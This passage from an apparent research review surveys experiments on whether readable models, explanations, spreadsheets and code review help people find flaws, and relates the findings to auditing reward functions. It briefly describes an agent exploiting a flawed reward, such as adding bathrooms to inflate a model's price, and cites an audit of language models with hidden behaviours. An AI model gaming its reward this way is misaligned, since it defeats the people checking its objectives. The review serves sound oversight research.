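People who saw two weights were about 0.9 standard deviations better at simulating the model than everyone else. People who saw eight weights were the worst, although they also had all the information they needed. Even the two-weight group's error of $132,000 is surprisingly large, because the two-feature formula for a one-bathroom apartment is just $1,000 per square foot plus $90,000. Many people evidently didn't do the calculation.

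Being able to simulate the model didn't lead people to follow it more closely. In a planned comparison, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference between the group that saw two weights and the group that had eight hidden ones. People were off by $331,000 on average without a model and by about $237,000 with one, but they would have been off by only about $165,000 if they had copied the model's rounded predictions.

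The second experiment, with 750 people, used New York prices divided by ten, in case the original prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were similar. People who saw two weights misjudged the model's prediction by $12,000 on average, against $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups, and again followed the model no more closely than the others did. In the first experiment, people who saw two weights had been a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than the group with eight hidden weights, but this difference didn't recur.

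Someone whose estimate is close to the model's may have followed the model or may have thought of that price independently. The third experiment, with 1,000 people, separated these possibilities by collecting estimates for all twelve apartments before anyone saw a model. The researchers then calculated each person's *weight of advice*,

$$\frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

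A person who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5.

The average was 0.64 in both groups that saw weights, and 0.55 and 0.60 in the groups that didn't. The planned comparison, 0.64 against 0.60, wasn't significant. But an appendix analysis of all four groups found a small, clearly significant effect of seeing the weights (p = 0.001). So visible weights may make people follow a model slightly more, and the paper's main text understates this by stressing the planned comparison.

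### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The oddest apartment in the first three experiments had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model predicted a price of about $1.5 million, including $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price. The other odd apartment was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula gives $1.19 million.

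People who saw the weights were worse at correcting such mistakes, though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to be better. For the three-bathroom apartment in the first experiment, their estimates were about $37,000 closer to the model's than those of people who couldn't see the weights. The test statistics imply modest effects of about 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the weights would have corrected the model less about 55% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

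For the real apartment, people's estimates were about equally far from the model's price whether or not they saw its weights, but those who saw the weights ended up further from the sale price. Both can be true because distance from the model's price doesn't show whether an estimate moved toward the sale price or away from it. People who saw no model gave more accurate estimates than people who saw one, with or without its weights.

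The gap disappeared in the third experiment, where people who first made their own estimates corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment about equally well whether or not they saw the weights.

### The overload explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that *information overload* caused the gap, meaning that the extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself and made them less likely to notice its strange layout. In the third experiment, people had studied each apartment before the weights appeared.

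Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen, could also have contributed. In the first two experiments, people's guess at the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. People who could see two weights guessed the model's high price well. People who couldn't see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and saw a lower number while estimating.

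The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guess and used only the two-feature model. It also included a 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms. Half the participants saw a warning in red on the odd apartments. According to the 2018 version of the paper, it said that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked people to take this into account. The average estimates were:

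| | Weights visible, no warning | Weights hidden, no warning | Weights visible, warning | Weights hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people again corrected less if they saw the weights, by about $110,000 for each apartment, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. Since there was no guess to anchor on, anchoring can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and shrank to about $50,000 for the smaller one, which wasn't statistically significant.

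The warning also helped people who couldn't see the weights, but neither group corrected the price by much. Even after the warning had told them which two features to look at, people took an average of $230,000 off the price of the larger apartment, although its extra bathrooms had added $700,000.

The results fit the overload explanation but don't prove it. Two weights and a constant are not much information. If overload were the cause, people should have done clearly worse with eight weights than with two, but the researchers note that the number of features had no strong effect on how well people corrected the model. Perhaps seeing the sum made the price look justified, in which case a warning would help for a different reason. The experiments didn't record what people looked at or how they reasoned, so they can't show which explanation is right.

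There is better evidence that long lists are hard to use. The group that saw eight weights was the worst at simulating the model, and its own price estimates for ordinary apartments were also slightly less accurate. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also reports an experiment with 796 people in which the simplest explanation method did best.

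### Do readable models cause overreliance?

*Overreliance* means following a model where it is wrong and the person could have done better without it. To measure it, researchers need to know what people would have thought on their own. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that participants may correctly predict a model's answer from their own knowledge of the subject, without using the explanation. It recommends including poor models, whose answers differ from what people already believe. The strange apartments served a similar purpose.

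In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) compared decisions made with an opaque model and with interpretable ones, controlling for prior beliefs. They also calculated how much a rational person would rely on the model given the same information. Interpretable models could lead people to rely on them more than that, and the amount of overreliance differed between models that most researchers would call equally interpretable. They conclude that transparency is "currently counterproductive" for getting people to rely on models appropriately. That is a strong conclusion for a workshop paper, but it agrees with the apartment results, and controlling for prior beliefs avoids one of their weaknesses.

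In a companion study, *What do we even know about interpretability?*, the same three researchers presented one model in two logically equivalent forms. One was a set of rules that output yes if all the conditions on any one of several lists were met, and the other added up points. People relied more on the points and made more serious errors with them. When the researchers replaced the whole-number points with decimals, which made the score look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules. Most of the readable rewards described so far are sums of points, often with tidy weights like 1, 0.5 and −10, so their simple appearance could make a reader less careful.

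A more recent experiment found little effect in either direction. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. About half saw curves showing how the model's prediction changed with temperature, time of day and four other features. Among participants who had to decide whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the curves chose it, compared with 60% of those who didn't. Average errors were 109 bicycles with the curves and 116 without, and neither difference was significant. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles raised use of the model much more, from 51% to 74%.

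This supports the finding that transparency doesn't greatly change how closely people follow a model. It provides little evidence about mistakes, because Bohlen and colleagues didn't include cases where the model was badly and recognisably wrong. They estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect as small as the one they observed, so they can't rule out a modest benefit.

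### Explanations that are cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) provides the main contrary evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh whether checking an explanation is worth the effort. Across their five studies, which involved 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance in some of the maze tasks. Solving a large maze takes time, but it is easy to check whether a drawn route crosses a wall. In one study that compared several kinds of explanation, people relied least on wrong answers when the explanation made the mistake most obvious.

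Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives a possible reason for earlier failures. When a task is easy, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, people can do it without the explanation. When it is hard, the explanation is often as hard to follow as the task.

The apartment model's weights let people verify its arithmetic, which was always correct. Its mistake was valuing a third bathroom in a tiny apartment at $350,000, and the display gave people nothing to check that value against. Similarly, the vacuum robot's owner could check its score without learning whether the weights were sensible.

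In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped people recognise an unfair model when it used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used another feature as a proxy for one. Recognising the unfairness wasn't enough to correct it, because the explanations also made people's final decisions less balanced between men and women.

More information about a model can increase unjustified support for it if the information leaves out the flaw. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate. The 83 participants saw eight candidates' profiles and the model's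 predictions. Some also saw its accuracy, and some saw charts and similar candidates as well. All this information was true but didn't reveal the model's rule.

People who saw the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two groups. Nobody worked out the whole rule. Anyone who saw the rule itself would probably have objected, so these results aren't evidence against readable models. They suggest that a bad line in a reward function could be easier to miss if accurate but irrelevant documentation surrounds it.

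How often people detect faults varies widely. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) lists some studies in which explanations let people detect wrong decisions at a high rate, and others in which people detected them about half the time or less often. In a study of discriminatory decisions, people detected the bias with 88.9% accuracy and described it correctly 66.7% of the time. The kind of fault and the kind of explanation seem to matter at least as much as whether there is an explanation.

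### From prices to rewards

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the flaw in their model by reading its weights, which showed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms if nothing else about the apartment changed. They used this to invent the three-bathroom apartments, and they note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. However, seeing the weights made the study's participants slightly worse at correcting the flaw.

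Participants judged one price at a time, and nobody asked them whether the formula as a whole was sound. The researchers looked for an input on which the formula would fail, which is closer to auditing a reward function. They had also built the model, so their success doesn't show how many outsiders would have found the flaw.

The participants were also members of the public who answered a dozen similar questions for a few dollars. Zhang, Tong and colleagues suggest in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that long series of similar decisions may themselves make people complacent. An auditor who spends a day on one reward function might be more careful, but expertise doesn't guarantee this. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students analysed chest X-rays with an AI's advice, and written explanations led them to over-rely on it. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024)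 found in *Interpretability Gone Bad* that machine-learning practitioners were less accurate when they had interpretability tools.

The bathroom weight isn't obviously wrong, because extra bathrooms in ordinary apartments usually come with extra bedrooms and more space. The weight therefore partly stands in for things the two-feature model leaves out. It fails when an apartment has extra bathrooms without extra bedrooms. A reward model learned from ordinary behaviour can fail in the same way, as in the earlier example of the dashboard light that comes on whenever a driver brakes.

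An agent trained on such a reward would create strange cases itself. It would be like a property developer whose pay depends on the model's price instead of the market's. Each bathroom added to an existing apartment would raise the model's price by $350,000, so the developer would keep adding them. Three-bathroom apartments like the one that was unusual for people in the experiment would become the developer's standard product.

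This makes judgements of odd cases relevant to rewards, even though the experiments weren't audits. People's judgement may also be easier to use on cases than on formulas. *Explaining Models* (2019) found that explanations of individual predictions exposed unfair cases better than explanations of the whole model. An auditor could use a program to search for the situations that a reward scores most highly, then estimate what each one is really worth before looking at the scores and weights. The third apartment experiment gives some support for that order, since people who made their own estimates first were no worse at correcting the model when they could see how it worked.

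## Data scientists using interpretability tools on flawed data

In the apartment experiments, members of the public judged one price at a time. Data scientists look for faults in whole models as part of their job, and some use software to visualize what a model has learned. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two such tools help data scientists notice faults.

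### Exact curves and after-the-fact shares

One of the tools fits an *additive model*, which has a separate curve for each feature and adds up their heights. If the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

where β₀ is a baseline and each *f* is a curve. A list of weights is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. If the baseline is −2.2 and the curves add nothing, the model predicts a probability of 10%. A feature that adds 1 raises this to 23%. Anyone who has all the curves has the whole model, so the plots are exact.

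The other tool, *SHAP*, explains a model that somebody has already trained and that may be too complicated to read. It divides a single prediction among the features, using a formula from game theory:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(B \text{ and } i) - v(B)\right]$$

The sum runs over all *d*! orders in which the *d* features could be added. *B* is the set of features added before feature *i* in a given order, and *v*(*B*) is the average prediction for a person when the model has only those features. Feature *i*'s share is therefore the average change in *v* when it is added.

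Suppose a model gives the average person a 20% chance of a high income. Given only a particular person's age, it predicts 30%. Given only their education, it predicts 40%, and given both, it predicts 70%. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 20. Education's share, calculated the same way, is 30. The shares add up to the 50-point rise, but they don't show that 20 of those points come from the combination of age and education.

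The shares also depend on how the software fills in the features it leaves out. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight ways to fill them in, and some gave quite different feature rankings. *InstaSHAP* (2025) suggests testing whether to trust SHAP by training an additive model on the same data and checking whether it predicts as well as the opaque one. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments the two models scored 0.907 and 0.904, so SHAP's plots were probably trustworthy by this standard.

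### Six problems in a census dataset

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about problems that often came up in their work, then built those problems into an exercise with 1994 US census data, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company explored the data and the model, six using the additive model's plots and five using SHAP's. Each answered ten questions, six of them about the problems.

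| Problem | How it appeared | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Age replaced with 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 |
| Outdated data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 |
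| Too few examples | A request to improve the model using 20 of its errors | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average. That average overstates how well they did, because the questions almost gave away the last two problems. Participants noticed the four faults in the data in only 11 of 44 chances (25%). The rate was this low even though each question named the feature with the fault, and any expression of confusion or suspicion, or any wish for more tests, counted as noticing.

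On a seven-point scale, the data scientists rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. They had missed three quarters of the faults in the data, so they should have been less confident, though the scale can't measure by how much.

The false ages produced a visible spike at 38. One participant saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the plot and the test used the same faulty data, so their agreement couldn't show that the ages were right.

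### Reading the plots and approving the model

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. Few could explain the score shown on the plots:

| Plot | Accurate | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis label | Didn't understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| One feature's effect | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43% | 47.6% |
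| Overall importance | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48% |

Still, about two thirds leaned towards calling the model ready to deploy, while 18.3% gave it a low rating and 14.2% were neutral. The researchers had rearranged the feature names for 97 participants so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as willing to deploy it as everyone else.

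Explaining a score in log odds is hard, and someone who can't do it could still see which bar is longest. On simpler questions about reading the plots, people did better with the additive model than with SHAP and found the work less taxing. This favours exact plots, but the two tools also drew their plots differently, which could have affected the results.

People who felt they understood the plots tended to read them more accurately (correlation 0.49), and those who read them more accurately were less willing to deploy the model. More experienced people were also modestly more sceptical.

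Many of the others invented reasons for what they saw. One approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people because they might have inherited assets. Another looked at the ages and asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?"

### The asthma curve

The best-known success for readable models used the same kind of curves. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to build an additive model of the risk of death. Hospitals could use such a model to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the model's curves showed a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma.

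Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent future patients with asthma home without that care.

Researchers first found this flaw in the mid-1990s, without the additive model. They had trained several kinds of model on pneumonia data, and one of them, a program that learned if-then rules, produced the rule that asthma lowers risk. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned it too. The researchers knew ways to correct a network for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else it had got wrong, so for patients they chose a less accurate model that they could read.

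Caruana and colleagues knew about the asthma pattern before they looked at the curve, so they knew what to look for. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had noticed in the earlier project. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they hadn't yet confirmed it.

They made another discovery from a strange-looking curve, in which the predicted risk barely changed for heart rates between 40 and 120. The data turned out to contain no patients in that range, apparently because the hospitals had recorded normal heart rates as 0. This is much like the false ages at 38, except that they checked the data instead of accepting the plot.

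### Why the asthma flaw was easy to recognise

The asthma flaw was unusually easy to catch. One curve showed the whole effect, so nobody had to add up several terms or imagine a sequence of events. The curve also showed asthma lowering the risk from pneumonia, when doctors have firm reasons to expect a lung disease to raise it.

Other curves in the same model are harder to judge, such as the one for age, where the predicted risk jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They also say the jump at 86 may be an artefact and propose checking it on other data. Most readers have no firm expectation about what should happen at 86, so they could easily accept a false explanation.

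An expert can easily edit the model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the overall predictions. Choosing how much asthma should raise the risk is harder, because the records contain little evidence of what happens to asthma patients who don't get intensive care. Related features, such as wheezing, could also carry part of the same pattern.

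Whether the asthma curve is a flaw depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) points out in the slides for a talk that the original model is good for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict what happens to patients who receive the usual care, whereas a doctor has to decide what care to give. An auditor who had the curves but didn't know the model's purpose couldn't say whether to change the asthma curve.

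### Checking a suspicion and discovering a flaw

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers and tested whether saliency maps, drawn as heat maps, exposed them. In one test, they trained a model on pictures in which every bird had a sky background and every dog had a bamboo forest. The model could sort the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, and the heat maps correctly highlighted the background.

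Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company selling dog-breed recognition software. Participants saw images, the model's predictions and one of three types of heat map, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For the three types of heat map, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds, and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most people noticed that the heat map for the background-reliant model hadn't highlighted what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected models with other faults more firmly, mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

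A later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes checking for a flaw from discovering one. People who already suspect a flaw can choose a test for it, but to discover one they must first work out what to suspect.

For example, the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty, and a model learned to estimate age from the tag. An auditor who suspected the tag could pick an X-ray that had one and check whether the heat map highlighted it, which it usually did. An auditor who didn't suspect it might look only at X-rays without tags, where the heat map had no tag to highlight. When the misleading cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, the methods worked poorly even if the auditor knew what to look for.

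Checking also produced false alarms, because heat maps often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. *Feature salience* (2026) finds that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task, which may explain these false alarms.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models, telling some of them about possible misleading cues. Besides heat maps, they tested scores for how much the model relied on particular concepts, such as stripes, and lists of the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The median ratings were:

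| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Misled model, not told | Sound model, told | Misled model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people who had both the warning and concept scores reliably rejected a misled model. This describes the ratings fairly, but the warning also lowered the rating that people with concept scores gave the sound model, so the gap between the models was one point with or without the warning. The warning may have made these people more suspicious without making them better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

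A readable model has an advantage here, because a reader who suspects nothing can still check whether each term makes sense. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, which a doctor could check with some patience. Caruana and colleagues' other model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000. The researchers showed only the six terms that added most to the risk for each of three patients. This can explain those patients' predictions, but it could easily miss a dangerous term that matters only for other patients.

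Even a short list doesn't guarantee that people will find the faults. In the census exercise, the questions directed people to the right feature without revealing what was wrong with it, and people still missed most of the faults.

### Recent studies

The image models in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments are now old, and newer explanations might work better. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about individual cases, with and without SHAP explanations. None of the eight versions of SHAP significantly improved their accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. The study had no planted faults, and participants judged cases instead of auditing the model. But it shows that confidence can still rise without an improvement in accuracy, even among professionals.

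Noticing a fault can also make people too distrustful. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested models that identify named concepts in an image and base their predictions on them. In one version of the display, each extra mistake about a concept lowered by 28% the odds that people would follow a correct prediction, but in the other, such mistakes made almost no difference. This was an exploratory analysis with at most two mistakes per image, so the result is tentative.

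Explanations in fluent prose may hide faults. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models turn SHAP values into short written explanations of energy forecasts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were less likely to flag unreliable forecasts based on abnormal data when they were given these explanations. This is only weak evidence about people, because both readers were language models, and well behind current ones.

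AI investigators have also had trouble discovering flaws. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent various tools for finding hidden behaviours in 56 language models, without telling it what the behaviours were. Some tools turned up useful evidence but didn't improve the agent's results, because the agent used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or couldn't turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. The data scientist who saw the spike at 38 and decided that it made sense similarly failed to form the right hypothesis from the evidence.

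## Finding seeded errors in spreadsheets and code by reading

The data scientists in the census exercise saw plots of what a model had learned and had to infer that the data behind it was faulty. Spreadsheets and programs require less inference, because the reader can check every formula or line. Researchers have long planted, or *seeded*, errors in both and counted how many of the errors people find.

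### Half the errors on a page

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), Galletta, Abraham and colleagues gave six small spreadsheets to 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students. Each spreadsheet contained at most two planted errors, which the researchers considered simple and conspicuous. Participants found about 55% of the errors. The accountants were better at finding accounting errors. Spreadsheet experts worked faster than novices but were no better at finding faulty formulas.

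A later experiment, reported in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), varied whether people could see the formulas. In it, 113 MBA students looked for eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet, some on paper and some on a screen. In both formats, some could look up the formulas and others saw only the resulting numbers. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type under its result. Participants again found only about half of the errors, and those who could look up the formulas did no better than those who couldn't.

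People can find a wrong formula without seeing it if they redo the sum. If a column lists costs of 200, 300 and 400 and gives a total of 500, they can tell that the last cost was left out. Someone who sees that the formula adds only two rows still has to realise that it should add three. For errors like this, seeing the numbers helps about as much as seeing the formula. The crash that scored 501 points in CARLA's driving reward was similar, since anyone with the scores could see that something was wrong.

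With about 23 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large benefit, of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, so formulas may still help by a smaller amount. The printout with formulas under the results also seemed to reduce how many correct cells people wrongly flagged. This result is exploratory, but it suggests that readability might do more to prevent false alarms than to expose errors.

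### What three readers miss together

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 undergraduates look for eight seeded errors in a spreadsheet and made sure they didn't rush. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three, and the groups reported 83%. No group found an error that all its members had missed on their own, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

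If every error had been equally easy to find and the students had worked independently, three students together would have found about 95% of the errors (1 − 0.37³), rather than 83%. They probably found fewer because they tended to miss the same ones. If five of the eight errors were easy, with each student having an 85% chance of finding them, and three were hard, with a 25% chance, the average student would find 63% and three students together would find 84%, close to what Panko observed. The three would find nearly all the easy errors but only 58% of the hard ones.

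Program code shows the same pattern, with lower detection rates. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono in which individuals found 23% of the seeded errors, teams of three found 44% on average, and the best team found 63%. Having three people approve a reward function would therefore help, but less than one would expect from their individual detection rates.

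A group can also ignore a member who is right. Panko and Halverson watched students build spreadsheets in teams and saw that teammates often dismissed correct warnings about certain errors. They called these Cassandra errors, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people found an average of 60% of the seeded errors (Panko, 2016, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*). In 14 laboratory studies, people working alone made errors in an average of 3.9% of the cells they filled in. At that rate, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas would start with about four errors. A reader who caught 60% of them would miss about 1.6 on average and would have about a 79% chance of missing at least one.

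Seeded errors might be unusually easy or hard to find, because researchers choose them. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) therefore used 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors of their own. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet without knowing whether it contained errors. They found 56% of the errors, so seeding doesn't seem to explain the low detection rates. They found 69% of the errors that came from carrying out a correct plan badly, such as typing the wrong number, but only 48% of those in which the plan itself was wrong. Only 16 errors were of the first kind, so chance could explain this difference.

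These inspectors were students, and they had much less time than professionals get. Aurigemma and Panko report that a commercial inspection takes about 50 hours per person, with a team of three to five.

### A penalty that isn't there

*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) distinguishes between mechanical slips (such as typing mistakes), logic errors (such as a wrong formula), and omissions (leaving out something that should be in the spreadsheet). The students in the 1999 experiment found omissions much less often than other errors.

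People are also bad at noticing their own omissions. Allwood watched students solve mathematical problems and recorded 327 errors. The students spontaneously caught 83% of their mistakes in carrying out a calculation, but they never noticed when they had skipped a step. Skipped steps were 9% of the errors they made but 29% of the errors left at the end.

A short reward function shows why omissions are so hard to find. Suppose the maker of the vacuum robot adds a penalty for falling downstairs and writes

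```python
def reward(step):
    total = 1.0 * step.grams_collected
    total -= 0.1 * step.minutes
    total -= 20 * step.falls_downstairs
    return total
```

Each of the five lines is correct, but the maker forgot the penalty for hitting the furniture. The evening of cleaning that scored 27 with the penalty scores 37 without it, and neither number looks wrong by itself.

With other kinds of error, the reader would have something to look at:

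| Error | Code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical slip | `total += 5 * step.collisions` | The robot gains points for hitting furniture |
| Error of logic | `total = 1.0 * step.grams_in_bin` | The robot earns points for the same dust at every step |
| Omission | No line | The robot loses nothing for hitting furniture |

A reader can find the slip just by asking whether a collision should add points. The logic error takes more thought, but the phrase "in bin" is a clue. In the version with the omission, each line is correct, so a reader could check them all and still approve a bad reward function. They can find the mistake only by thinking of furniture themselves, because the code contains no clue to it.

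Some omissions do leave a clue. Aurigemma and Panko describe an experiment by Anderson in which 65 people, with nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience on average, found only 37% of 15 seeded errors. The error they found most often was a formula that left out a variable, which 58% caught, while only 32% caught a typing error in the data. The missing variable was probably visible elsewhere on the sheet, so a careful reader could notice that the formula didn't use it. If the vacuum robot's records include a count called `step.collisions`, someone could notice that the reward function doesn't use it. But if the robot has no bump sensor, even the list of available measurements won't show that collisions are missing.

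Software teams try to solve this problem by telling inspectors what a program is for before they read it. In the standard method, which Fagan developed at IBM, the developer first explains the requirements to the team. Panko (2006), in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*, reports that a round of such inspection typically removes 60% to 80% of the errors. An auditor of a reward function could similarly ask its owner what the robot must avoid, and write down the answers before reading the code. The answers will help the auditor notice that a hazard such as furniture is missing from the code only if the owner remembers to mention it.

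### Confidence after a careful reading

Panko's 1999 participants were overconfident when they worked alone. In an older experiment by Brown and Gould, nine highly experienced developers each built three spreadsheets. On average, they said they were "quite confident" in their spreadsheets, but 63% contained errors. Excluding omissions, the figure was 44%, so about five of the 27 spreadsheets were wrong only because the developer had left something out.

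Panko suggests that people judge their accuracy by the errors they notice. Someone who finds five of eight errors remembers those five and doesn't know they missed three. The more errors people find, the more thorough they feel, although a high count may also mean that there were many errors to begin with.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

Programmers routinely read one another's code before using it, and some experiments plant a security vulnerability in the code being reviewed. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program for managing employees' holidays. There were two versions of the program, and each failed to check something that a user had entered. One put an employee's ID straight into a database command, so an attacker could type part of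 a command instead. This attack, called *SQL injection*, appears in many textbooks. The other version accepted any whole number, including negative ones that would give the user an unfair benefit.

Both vulnerabilities exist because the programmer left out a check. Participants were much better at finding the first, where the code contained a familiar and suspicious database command. To find the second, they had to imagine someone entering a negative number, much as a reader of the vacuum robot's reward has to imagine the robot tipping out dust.

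After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and asked those who had missed it to look again. Many then found it, but 60 of the 146 participants (41%) still didn't. Since everyone got the warning, some of the improvement might have come from reading the code a second time.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) removed this ambiguity by randomly assigning 150 people to different instructions before a single review. The code, 160 lines for registering users on a website, had two vulnerabilities. It wrote sensitive user information to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break. Two groups also had a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen to fit the code. Both lists included items that pointed towards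 the two vulnerabilities.

| Instructions | People | Found the error log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Asking people to look for security problems raised the detection rate, averaged over the two vulnerabilities, from 12% to 54% in the three groups that were asked. This is about four and a half times as high. The paper's figure of eight times is an odds ratio. Everyone saw the same code, so readability did not cause the improvement.

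Neither checklist significantly improved detection, although the results don't rule out a useful benefit. The tailored list's true effect on detection of the MD5 flaw could be anywhere from a drop of about 13 percentage points to a gain of 28. Some participants ignored the list or read it only after finishing the review. Others lacked the knowledge to use it, including one who wrote, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable". A checklist can remind an auditor to check the size of a penalty, but the auditor still has to know what size would be right.

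Asking people to look for security problems may also have made them more likely to flag sound code. Braz and colleagues scored only the two planted vulnerabilities, so the improvement can't be weighed against a false alarm rate. More than two thirds of the people who opened the experiment left before finishing it, so those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

Even reviewers who know they are looking for security flaws can do badly. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, tested manual review on web applications with SQL injection vulnerabilities and found it relatively ineffective. They warned that it could be impractical because finding a vulnerability takes several reviewers.

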